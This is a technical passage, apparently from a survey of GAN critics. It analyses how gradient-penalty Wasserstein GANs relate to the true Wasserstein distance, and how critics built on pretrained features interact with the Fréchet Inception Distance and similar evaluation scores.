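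Birrell combines this term with sampling and optimisation errors to bound how far the trained generator's divergence from P exceeds the smallest achievable one. The sampling terms depend on the complexity of the critic class and of its compositions with the generator. Random variation around their average size is small. For the KL loss with r = 1 and 10,000 data points and noise draws, it adds at most 0.05 with 95% probability. The theorem allows unbounded data and noise but requires bounded critics. Its guarantee is in the restricted divergence defined by H, so a bound in W1 still needs a comparison like that of Kunkel and Trabs.

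## Case 6: gradient-penalty Wasserstein GANs on images, judged by Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein GAN needs a critic with slope at most 1, but ordinary networks have no such limit. The usual remedy is to penalise the critic's gradient, which changes the objective, so even a perfect critic no longer gives W1. Image generators trained this way still produce convincing pictures, while those trained with critics that approximate W1 between small batches more closely produce blurry ones. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, conclude that these GANs succeed because they fail to approximate W1. The evidence supports this for W1 between small batches of images, but not for W1 between P and Q themselves.

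### Weight clipping and the gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues clip every weight to a small interval, which gives all critics a common slope limit K. K depends heavily on the architecture. If a neuron has 200 inputs and every weight is at most 0.01 in absolute value, its absolute weights sum to at most 2, so a layer of such neurons can at most double the largest change in its inputs. Ten such layers can multiply that change by at most 1,024. With 50 inputs per neuron, ten layers can multiply it by at most 0.001.

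Not knowing K is harmless (see the opening section), but clipped networks can represent only some of the functions with slope up to K. Clipping therefore replaces W1 with the IPM of a smaller class of functions, which can rank generators differently.

Gulrajani and co-authors replaced clipping with a gradient penalty in 2017. The critic now maximises

E_P f − E_Q f − λ E_z (|∇f(z)| − 1)²,

where λ is usually 10. To draw z, the algorithm picks a real point and a generated point independently, then a random point on the line between them. The target slope is 1 because the best critic for W1 has slope 1 along the lines on which the optimal plan moves mass. That plan is unknown, so the method uses random pairs instead, and on those lines the best critic may be flatter. A one-sided version penalises only slopes above 1.

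Both versions penalise the critic for exceeding slope 1 but still allow it, whereas the GroupSort networks of Case 2 enforce the limit through their architecture. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, also describes zero-centred penalties, which are meant to help training converge. They penalise any slope at real images and have no target slope of 1.

### The penalised objective as a congested-transport cost

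Milne and Nachman (2021) show in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* that the one-sided penalty replaces W1 with the cost of moving Q to P when crowded routes are more expensive.

Describe the movement by a flow w, a vector at each point that gives the direction and amount of mass passing through. For any flow that carries Q to P,

E_P f − E_Q f = ∫ ∇f · w ≤ ∫ |∇f| |w|.

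If slopes cannot exceed 1, the right-hand side is at most ∫ |w|, and the smallest such total over all flows is W1. With the penalty, the critic may choose a steeper slope s at each point. Let σ(x) be the density of the penalised points z. The critic's best choice maximises

|w| s − λσ (s − 1)² over s ≥ 1,

which gives s = 1 + |w|/(2λσ) and the value |w| + |w|²/(4λσ). The penalised objective is therefore at most

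∫ ( |w| + |w|² / (4λσ) ) dx

for every flow. Milne and Nachman prove that the best critic and the best flow make the two sides equal, provided that P and Q have bounded densities on a bounded convex domain. (Their λ is twice the one used here.)

The first term is the ordinary transport cost. The second is the congestion cost, which grows with the square of the traffic at a point and is lower where σ is large, so Milne and Nachman compare σ to a local speed limit.

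For two single points at distance θ, a direct calculation gives the same formula. All the mass travels along one line, σ is 1/θ there, and the objective is θ + θ²/(4λ). With λ = 10:

| W1 | Slope of the best critic | Critic's gap | Objective after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.025 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 80 |

The objective always exceeds W1 unless P = Q. To see by how much, take the 1-Lipschitz function that attains W1 and multiply it by v. Its gap is v·W1 and its penalty is at most λ(v − 1)². The best v gives

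penalised objective ≥ W1 + W1²/(4λ).

Milne and Nachman prove a bound of this form with an unspecified constant. At W1 = 40, λ would have to be at least 1,000 to reduce the excess to 1%.

Their theorem covers only the one-sided penalty, but the lower bound extends to the two-sided one when P and Q have densities on a bounded domain. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) shows that functions with slope exactly 1 almost everywhere can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on such a domain. When one of these slope-1 functions is multiplied by v, the two penalties are equal.

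When the real and generated distributions are each a single point, the objective increases with W1, so minimising one minimises the other. In general, the congestion cost also depends on how the mass is arranged, so two generators with the same W1 can have different objective values.

Some recent papers still equate the gradient-penalty objective with the Wasserstein distance. For example, *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026), which is about generating images of bacterial colonies from genomes, describes the gradient-penalty GAN as optimising the Wasserstein distance. In contrast, *On the approximation of posterior laws in compound loss models* (2026) notes that a restricted critic's optimum is at most W1 and may be smaller. This upper bound requires critics that are truly 1-Lipschitz, so it does not apply to critics trained with a gradient penalty.

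### Measured gaps between the critic's value and W1

An ideal penalised critic overestimates W1, but a real critic is a finite network that has trained for a limited time. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, compared critics with exact values. They took two sets of 512 images from the same collection, trained each critic for 500 steps on the full sets, and computed the true W1 with a standard transport solver:

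| Images | True W1 | Weight clipping | Gradient penalty | c-transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12.65 | 2.03 | 4.21 | 12.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.78 | 4.00 | 11.10 | 24.77 |
| CelebA | 43.07 | 20.93 | 28.17 | 43.06 |

The c-transform method avoids the slope limit. It lets f be any function and pairs it with

f^c(y) = min over x of { |x − y| − f(x) },

then maximises E_P f + E_Q f^c. The maximum is exactly W1. In practice the minimum runs only over the real images in the current batch.

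The gradient-penalty estimates are low because the network is limited and the training is short. The penalty itself pushes the ideal value above W1, so it cannot explain the low estimates. In a longer run on CIFAR-10, the clipping and penalty estimates had still not fully converged after 15,000 steps.

Stanczuk and colleagues trained the critic for much longer, with 300,000 updates on batches of 64. They used two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the W1 distance between the sets is 41.21. They also varied λ, the batch size, the learning rate and the architecture. After normalisation, the estimates were about a tenth of the true distance.

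The normalisation corrects for critics that are too steep. A critic with Lipschitz constant K has a gap of at most K·W1, so dividing the gap by K gives a lower bound on W1. K is hard to compute for a network, so Stanczuk and colleagues divide by the steepest slope they find on the lines between real and generated samples. That slope cannot exceed K, so the result is at least as large as the bound obtained with K, which favours the critic.

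Dividing by the maximum slope can understate how good a critic is. Suppose a critic is perfect except in one tiny region where its slope is 10. Its gap is almost exactly W1, but its normalised value is a tenth of that. Even the ideal penalised critic's slope varies with congestion, so its normalised value can fall below W1. A low normalised value therefore does not imply that the critic is wrong at most images.

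Both sets came from CIFAR-10. If they were random draws, they represent the same distribution, and the 41.21 is entirely due to sampling. A critic could then reach that true value only by memorising which images were in which set. Case 1 described insensitivity to such sampling differences as an advantage. The results of Mallasto and colleagues fit this reading, since training on batches of 64 instead of all 512 images lowered the penalty estimate on CIFAR-10 from 11.10 to 3.59.

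Stanczuk and colleagues also trained a complete GAN on a two-dimensional mixture of eight normal distributions, where sampling is much less of a problem. At the end of training, the true distance was 6.92 times the normalised loss. They estimated the true distance from 1,000 points from each distribution, and two such samples are some distance apart even when P = Q. Both quantities were close to zero by then, so part of the ratio may come from sampling.

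### A benchmark with known distances and gradients

Korotin and colleagues built pairs of distributions for which they knew both W1 and the best critic. They started with a function f* that is the minimum of several cones |x − a| + b, so its slope is 1 almost everywhere. They then moved each point of a distribution straight towards the tip of the cone that gives the minimum there. Along this path f* falls by exactly the distance moved, which proves that the movement is optimal and that f* is the best critic. For the image pairs, the starting distribution came from a trained generator with a little added noise.

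The gradient-penalty critic, with λ = 10, greatly overestimated W1. Korotin and colleagues report its gap without subtracting the penalty or normalising. The scaling argument above predicts a value close to theirs. If the critic is f* multiplied by the best constant, its slope is 1 + W1/20 and its gap is W1 + W1²/20:

| Image pair | True W1 | Predicted gap | Measured gap | W1 recovered from the measured gap |
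|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 cone | 29.66 | 73.6 | 66.25 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 cones | 18.82 | 36.5 | 36.16 | 18.7 |
| CelebA, 1 cone | 58.24 | 227.8 | 212.07 | 55.9 |
| CelebA, 16 cones | 29.78 | 74.1 | 64.38 | 27.3 |

The last column gives the value of W1 found by solving the formula, which is within 9% of the truth in all four cases. These are single runs, but they suggest that most of the overestimate is a predictable effect of the penalty. Korotin and colleagues are right that the raw value is a poor estimate of W1, but a simple correction would have made it fairly accurate on these pairs.

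These pairs are easier than the two sets of photographs because f* has a simple shape, whereas the best critic for two sets of 10,000 images must fit 20,000 separate points. On the benchmark's synthetic pairs, the penalised critic's gradient was less accurate when f* was more complex. In 128 dimensions, the cosine between that gradient and the true one (1 means the same direction) was 0.92 with 4 cones and 0.56 with 256.

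### Minibatches and the preference for cluster centres

Training compares small random batches (minibatches), and W1 between two minibatches can be far from W1 between P and Q. Stanczuk and colleagues measured W1 between pairs of samples of up to 10,000 points, both drawn from the same 20-dimensional standard normal distribution, so the true distance was zero. By extrapolation, they estimate that bringing the measured distance down to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points.

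This error also changes which generator looks best. Stanczuk and colleagues cite a proof by Bellemare and co-authors that minimising the average batch distance can select the wrong distribution, even for a biased coin. Suppose 1% of images contain a hat, and we compare only how often hats appear. About 53% of batches of 64 images contain no hat, so the average difference in frequency is smallest for a generator that never produces one.

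In high dimensions the bias favours averages, as with the constant generator in Case 1. Points from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions are about 10 from the mean but about 14.1 from each other. A batch of copies of the mean is therefore closer to a real batch than another real batch is. In experiments by Stanczuk and colleagues, the copies of the mean were closer once the dimension exceeded 15.

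They also prove that geometric k-medians clustering gives the distribution on k points with the smallest W1 distance to the data set. The clustering chooses k centres to minimise the average distance from a data point to its nearest centre, and the distribution weights each centre by the share of data in its cluster.

1. Fix any k points. Every data point must travel at least as far as the nearest of them, so W1 is at least the average of these distances. Sending each data point to its nearest centre attains this minimum.
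2. Now choose the k points to minimise that average. This is the definition of geometric k-medians.

The batch of k images closest to the whole data set consists of k cluster centres, apart from the weights. For faces, each centre resembles a blurred average of similar photographs. The theorem does not quite cover training, which compares a generated batch with another random batch instead of the whole data set. Stanczuk and colleagues did not prove that the result extends to this case, but they tested it on CelebA. The average distance to a batch of real faces was 39.44 for the cluster centres, 47.91 for copies of the average face, and higher still for a second batch of real faces.

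GANs that accurately minimise the batch distance do produce such images. Mallasto and colleagues trained face generators for 50,000 steps with each method. The c-transform critic estimated the batch distance best, but its faces looked like averages of clusters. The gradient penalty gave the best images, and clipping produced no meaningful images in that time. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same contrast between the c-transform and the penalty with a newer architecture at higher resolution. Their penalised loss did not fall as the images improved, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues had reported that their clipped critic's loss tracked image quality well.

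Milne and Nachman speculate that congestion may protect the gradient penalty from this averaging, since moving all the mass to one point should create heavy traffic. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. For the normal distribution in 100 dimensions from the earlier example, with λ = 10 and an unrestricted critic trained to its optimum on each pair of batches, the penalised objective is about 19.1 between two real batches and 12.5 between a real batch and copies of the mean. The collapsed generator still gets the lower value, and by a wider margin than in W1.

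A more likely explanation is that the penalised critic learns differences that persist across many batches, rather than fitting each batch separately, because the same network carries over from one batch to the next. The c-transform method also keeps its network, but it takes its minimum over the images in the current batch, which ties the objective to that batch.

### The pixelwise metric

W1 also requires a distance between individual images, and these GANs use the Euclidean distance between pixel values. For two batches of equal size, W1 is the average distance between paired images when they are matched one-to-one to make that average as small as possible.

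This distance often disagrees with human judgement. For example, shifting a 64 × 64 image of alternating black and white columns (pixel values 0 and 1) sideways by one pixel changes every value, so the distance between the two images is 64, although they look the same. A uniform mid-grey image is only 32 from each of them. Stanczuk and colleagues give examples of photographs where a slightly altered copy is further from the original than an unrelated picture is.

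To test whether the pixel metric causes the blur, the researchers tried to remove the other two causes, minibatch sampling and an imperfect critic. They used the Sinkhorn divergence, which adds a penalty of strength ε to the transport problem, then corrects the result so that the divergence from a distribution to itself is zero. With ε = 100, the divergence between two samples from the 20-dimensional normal was already close to zero at 500 points. A face generator trained with a critic for this divergence, at ε = 1,000, still produced blurry images. They then removed the critic and computed the divergence directly between batches, with ε from 0.01 to 100. The images were still blurry and lacked diversity.

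Stanczuk and colleagues conclude that the pixel metric is the fundamental problem. The experiments make this plausible, since every variant used pixel distances and every variant failed. But they don't fully separate the metric's effect from that of minibatch sampling error, because no run removed that error while still minimising W1. A small ε keeps the divergence close to W1 but leaves the sampling error, while a large ε makes the error small but moves the divergence away from W1 and towards an MMD.

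The pixel metric also cannot explain the blur on its own. W1 is zero when Q = P, whatever distance we use between images, so minimising the true W1 does not favour blurry images if the generator can produce P. The metric matters when the generator cannot produce P, when training stops early, or when batches give a biased estimate, because it then determines which errors count as small.

W1 between whole images in pixel space may therefore be the wrong metric for this case, and a critic that estimates it poorly may be closer to what users want. For example, *Generating natural images with direct Patch Distributions Matching* (2022) notes that, under certain conditions, training with a discriminator that classifies small patches amounts to matching the distribution of patches. The paper's own method directly minimises a version of the Wasserstein distance between patch distributions. Other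 evaluations, such as those in Case 7, compare features from a pretrained network.

### Whether missing W1 helps

Stanczuk and colleagues claim that the gradient-penalty loss is not a meaningful approximation of W1, and that this failure is why the images are good. The evidence for the first claim is strong when it is about the loss's raw value. Whether the second claim holds depends on which W1 we mean.

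The generator never uses the critic's value, only its gradient. Each generated image moves in the direction in which the critic rises fastest, so a critic that is three times too steep everywhere still moves every image in the right direction. The usual optimiser, Adam, also rescales the gradient by its recent size, so a constant factor has little effect. Korotin and colleagues therefore measured the cosine between each method's gradient and the true gradient for W1:

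| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 cone | CIFAR-10, 16 cones | CelebA, 1 cone | CelebA, 16 cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| c-transform on minibatches | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Exact transport between samples | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The gradient penalty gives by far the most accurate direction. The c-transform, which gave the best batch distances but blurry faces, does much worse. Even exact transport between samples of 4,096 images gives a less accurate direction than the gradient penalty, because it matches the particular images sampled. On this evidence, the gradient penalty produces better images and also comes closer to minimising W1 between P and Q. Its success may come from estimating the batch distance poorly, but there is little reason to attribute it to a poor estimate of W1 itself.

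In Biau and colleagues' experiments in Case 2, the critic's distance tended to rise and fall with W1, which also suggests that an inaccurate value can be useful. Those experiments used two-dimensional mixtures and critics with strictly limited slopes, so they are only indirect evidence about images. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the critic as a neural approximation to the optimal scoring function for W1. On the image benchmark, this description fits the direction of the critic's gradient reasonably well, but not its scale.

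The benchmark has limits too. Korotin and colleagues trained the penalised critic for 20,000 steps on each fixed image pair, and continued until the cosine stopped improving. In a GAN the critic usually gets at most ten steps before the generator changes, although it starts from its previous weights. Korotin and colleagues did not test the critics in GAN training, and they caution that their artificial pairs may not represent real uses. Accurate gradients may not be necessary either, since spectral normalisation improved the bedroom images in Case 5 even though critics using it had cosines of only 0.35 to 0.42 on the image pairs.

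That result fits another explanation Stanczuk and colleagues consider, that limiting the critic's slope helps regardless of the loss. In their experiments on the eight-mode mixture, a strictly 1-Lipschitz critic improved both the Wasserstein GAN and the original log-loss GAN. They also cite a study by Lucic and co-authors that compared seven GAN losses on four data sets, with 100 random settings for each loss. No loss was consistently best, and with suitable settings the original GAN came close to the gradient-penalty version.

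These findings weaken the case for the Wasserstein loss in particular, but they do not show that W1 is irrelevant. The theorem of Kunkel and Trabs in Case 5 connects the log loss with Lipschitz discriminators to W1, even though, as Stanczuk and colleagues say, 1-Lipschitz functions have no theoretical connection to estimating the JS divergence. Both kinds of GAN may therefore reduce W1 between P and Q, although neither loss measures it accurately.

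## Case 7: critics on pretrained features, judged by Fréchet Inception Distance

Researchers mostly judge image GANs by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a pretrained classifier extracts from real and generated images. If the critic also works on pretrained features, the distance the generator is trained to minimise becomes more like FID, and FID usually improves. On some data sets, though, people preferred the images of a generator with a worse FID.

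### The formula and its blind spots

Heusel and co-authors proposed FID in 2017. It uses Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet data set. Just before its final layer, the network describes each image x by 2,048 numbers, the features φ(x). Let μ_P and Σ_P be the mean and covariance matrix of these features under P, and μ_Q and Σ_Q those under Q. Then

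FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^(1/2) ),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. With a single feature it reduces to

(μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)².

If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under P, and mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.8 under Q, the result is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

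FID is a form of moment matching, so it cannot distinguish two feature distributions with the same mean and covariance, such as the normal distribution and the fair coin in the opening section. It also does not detect changes to the images that leave their features the same. The reference is usually the training set, so a generator that copies the training images gets an almost perfect score.

The Fréchet Inception Distance also depends on how we compute it. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, scored one face generator at 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and at 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Replacing the original Inception-v3 with the version supplied with PyTorch lowered the score to 3.69.

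### Which parts of the general bound carry over

Neither FID nor its square root is an IPM. Replacing half of Q with P halves every critic's gap, and therefore every IPM. Let P and Q be normal with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2, so that √FID is 2. The equal mixture of P and Q has mean 1 and variance 2, so its √FID from P is 1.08, not the 1 it would be if √FID were an IPM.

The square root does obey the triangle inequality, so we can still separate the sampling error from the training error. But no class of functions defines FID, so the comparison step needs a substitute for H. Shift the features so that their mean under P is zero. Let H contain the linear functions a·φ(x) with ‖a‖ ≤ 1, and the quadratics φ(x)ᵀBφ(x), where B is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. Then

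FID ≤ d_H + 2 d_H².

The linear functions bound the first term of FID by d_H². The Powers–Størmer inequality bounds the trace term by the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of Σ_P − Σ_Q. The quadratics bound that sum by d_H + d_H², where the d_H² comes from converting mean squares to covariances.

The general bound d_H ≤ d_F + 2 E(H,F) now applies. A critic controls FID if it can approximate linear and quadratic functions of the Inception features. A critic on the features of another ImageNet classifier can probably do this with a smaller network than a critic on pixels can. But a low FID does not bound W1, or the distance defined by a critic that detects differences not captured by the Inception features.

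### Lowering FID without changing the generator

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first examined which parts of an image affect FID most. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and traced the effect on FID to regions of the added image. They used FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces. ImageNet has no class for people, and FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where the classifier detected things like seat belts and bow ties.

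Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then lowered FID by selecting images. For most data sets, they drew 250,000 images from StyleGAN2, a GAN whose critic learns from pixels. They gave each image a weight, adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities. As a check, they also computed the Fréchet distance on features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions.

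On FFHQ, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, while the version computed with CLIP features fell only from 2.76 to 2.64. Across five data sets, FID fell by 42% to 72% and the CLIP version by 4% to 11%. The selected images looked no better to the researchers. Obvious flaws were about as common among the images with the highest weights as among those with the lowest.

The selection also reduced an MMD with a Gaussian kernel, computed on the same Inception features, by 87% to 95%. This MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, whereas FID compares only their means and covariances. A fuller comparison of the same features would therefore have been misleading too, which suggests that the blind spot was in the features rather than in FID's summary of them. The selection did bring Q closer to P, mainly in the mix of ImageNet classes that the network detects, but few users would regard that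 as better image quality.

### Projected GANs

Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, built the critic on pretrained features in three stages:

1. A frozen EfficientNet-Lite1, another ImageNet classifier, produces feature maps at four depths.
2. Fixed random convolutions mix these maps across channels and depths, so that the critic cannot rely on a few prominent features.
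3. Four small networks, one for each depth, learn to separate real from generated images. The generator trains against the sum of their outputs.

They avoided Inception so that the critic and the score would not share a network. For the log loss with unlimited discriminators, they prove that the generator is optimal exactly when the features of P and Q have the same distribution at every depth. Their experiments instead use a hinge loss, which stops rewarding the critic once it separates the two kinds of image by a fixed margin. The theorem does not cover differences that the features discard, but the shallow layers keep most of the image, and they mattered in practice. After a short training run, a critic on the deepest features alone gave an FID five times that of an ordinary pixel critic, while one using all four depths with mixing gave about a quarter of the pixel critic's FID.

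On LSUN-Church, a set of 126,000 photographs of churches, StyleGAN2 reached an FID of 3.39 after its critic had processed 88 million real images. The Projected GAN passed that score after 1.1 million images, in under three hours instead of five days, and eventually reached 1.59. It used the same learning rate and batch size on every data set and needed no gradient penalty.

Knowledge of ImageNet classes cannot explain the whole improvement. Sauer and colleagues built critics on two networks of similar design, and the network trained on captions gave a better (lower) FID than the one trained on ImageNet, 3.80 compared with 4.40.

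### Where people disagreed with FID

Sauer and colleagues also asked 28 people to compare sheets of nine images from ten data sets. The choices were the Projected GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA (a version of StyleGAN2 for limited data), FastGAN and real images. The Projected GAN had the lowest FID on all ten data sets, but its results with people were mixed:

| Data set | FID, StyleGAN2-ADA | FID, Projected GAN | Fidelity wins, StyleGAN2-ADA | Fidelity wins, Projected GAN |
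|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 7.32 | 3.39 | 32% | 5% |
| Churches | 5.85 | 1.59 | 16% | 9% |
| Landscapes | 15.99 | 6.92 | 21% | 17% |
| Bedrooms | 11.53 | 1.52 | 5% | 16% |
| Pokémon | 40.38 | 26.36 | 10% | 38% |
| All ten | | | 15% | 25% |

The wins are shares of all comparisons, and real images won most of the rest. StyleGAN2-ADA won more often on fidelity in four of the ten data sets. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the one for faces is not. On faces, the Projected GAN had less than half the FID of StyleGAN2-ADA but won far fewer fidelity comparisons. It also won fewer diversity comparisons, 12% against 24%.

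Kynkäänniemi and colleagues repeated the comparison on faces, using a Projected GAN and a StyleGAN2 with similar FID and recall. The Projected GAN produced more distorted faces, and StyleGAN2 had a clearly better Fréchet distance on CLIP features. They concluded that the generator had picked up some of the critic's ImageNet features, which lowered FID without improving the faces. CLIP features are not a complete safeguard, because in Sauer and colleagues' own measurements on faces, the Projected GAN also scored better on the CLIP version, though by a smaller margin than on FID.

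These comparisons change the generator as well as the critic, because the Projected GAN uses FastGAN's generator with wider layers. Comparing it with FastGAN comes closer to isolating the critic's effect. Over all ten data sets, the Projected GAN won 25% of fidelity comparisons and FastGAN won 6%. For diversity, the figures were 27% and 7%. The feature critic therefore brought real improvements, although FID exaggerated its advantage over StyleGAN2 on faces.

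Making the critic more like the score helps only if the score tracks what we want. Suppose a generator has limited capacity, so its error in background objects, u, and its error in faces, v, must add up to 1. Let the score be u² + 0.01v², which gives faces very little weight. Training with a critic that measures u² + v² gives u = v = 0.5 and a score of 0.25. Training with a critic identical to the score gives u = 0.01, v = 0.99 and a score of 0.01. The score improves by 96%, but the error in faces nearly doubles. If the generator could make both errors zero, training with either critic would give that result.

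### Critics on pixels and on diffusion models

Some recent GANs still don't use pretrained features. R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues built around the relativistic loss from Case 1, trains its critic from scratch on pixels. Its FID on FFHQ is 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. StyleGAN-XL, whose critic uses pretrained ImageNet features, scores 2.19, but the R3GAN paper lists it separately because of possible leakage. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but lower recall (0.47 against 0.57), so FID alone can't settle which is better.

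Adversarial losses also help to distil diffusion models, which means training a generator to do in a few steps what the original model does in many. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) distils the diffusion model SiT-XL/2 and then refines the result against a critic. The critic starts from the diffusion model's weights, so its features come from learning to remove noise, whereas FID uses Inception features. The critic and FID are therefore less closely related than in a Projected GAN. However, the reported result comes from the checkpoint with the lowest FID, so FID influenced the choice of model.

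Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, use a critic to improve quality and leave the number of steps unchanged. Their main critic works on frozen features from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. They compared it with the same amount of extra training without a critic:

| Measure | Features used | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
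| FID (lower is better) | Inception | 33.27 | 28.59 |
| CMMD, an MMD (lower is better) | CLIP | 0.836 | 0.736 |
| Rate at which fine detail fades (2.19 for real photographs) | none | 2.59 | 2.24 |

The last row is especially useful because it involves no pretrained network. It measures how fast the strength of a pattern in the image falls as the pattern gets finer. The critic restored fine detail to almost its natural level. It did more than sharpen the images, because when Lin and colleagues sharpened the originals to the same level of detail, FID fell only to 32.3. With the critic, recall also rose from 0.361 to 0.406, and the images followed their text prompts slightly better.

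TOPIQ, another of their scores, is less convincing. It rates an image without comparing it to real ones. It rose from 0.71 to 0.77, but real photographs score only 0.57, so the gain moved the generator further from P.

### Training directly on the Fréchet distance

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, removed the mismatch by using FID as the training loss. FID is not an average over images, so small batches give poor estimates of it. A batch of 1,024 images, for example, is too small to determine a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. Training on single batches raised the FID of their starting model from 3.31 to 3.84. Keeping running averages of the feature statistics over many batches, and computing gradients only for the current one, reduced it to 0.81. This is lower than the 1.68 scored by real photographs from ImageNet's validation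 set, which is possible because a generator can match the statistics of the training set more closely than new photographs do.

To compare results across features, they divide each Fréchet distance by the distance between the validation photographs and the training set on the same features. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as the validation photographs are. They average this ratio over six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP and CLIP. MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP and CLIP learned from captions.

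| Features in the training loss | FID | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio | Average of six ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 3.31 | 10.1 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.5 | 21.1 | 10.8 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.1 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

Training on Inception features cut FID by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Training on DINOv2 or SigLIP worsened FID but improved the average ratio. Yang and colleagues judged that the model with the lowest FID did not produce the best images. In a stress test with a learning rate 100 times higher, the model's FID was 2.09, still better than at the start, but its average ratio was 50.7 and its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

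Seventeen people also cast 2,929 votes on models trained with the three-network loss. They preferred these models to the starting models in all three families tested, so direct optimisation did improve the images. They still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images, even though the generator's FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a more direct example of a low score with poor images in *AdvFD*. They froze a generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, with FID as the only objective. The noise was clearly visible, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. They saw a milder version of the problem when they trained another generator on the Inception distance. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, that distance fell by 29.4% while the distance on CLIP features rose by 8.5%.

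Their remedy brings back a critic. Alongside the frozen SigLIP, Inception and MAE features, they train a further feature network to make the Fréchet distance between real and generated images as large as possible. Multiplying its features by c would multiply the distance by c², so they rescale the features to give the real images a fixed covariance. They then measure the average ratio on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, none of which they use in training:

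| Training of JiT-B, one of six generators tested | FID | Ratio on unused features |
|---|---|---|
| frozen features only | 1.00 | 8.45 |
| with an added critic on image patches | 0.90 | 8.90 |
| with an added trainable feature network | 0.79 | 6.03 |

The patch critic improved FID but made the other score worse, so not just any extra critic will improve both. The trainable network did improve both, although it started from Inception, whose blind spots had allowed the noise pattern. When Gao and colleagues froze this extra network, all their scores got worse. They attribute the benefit to its continued training, which lets it respond to new errors as the generator changes.
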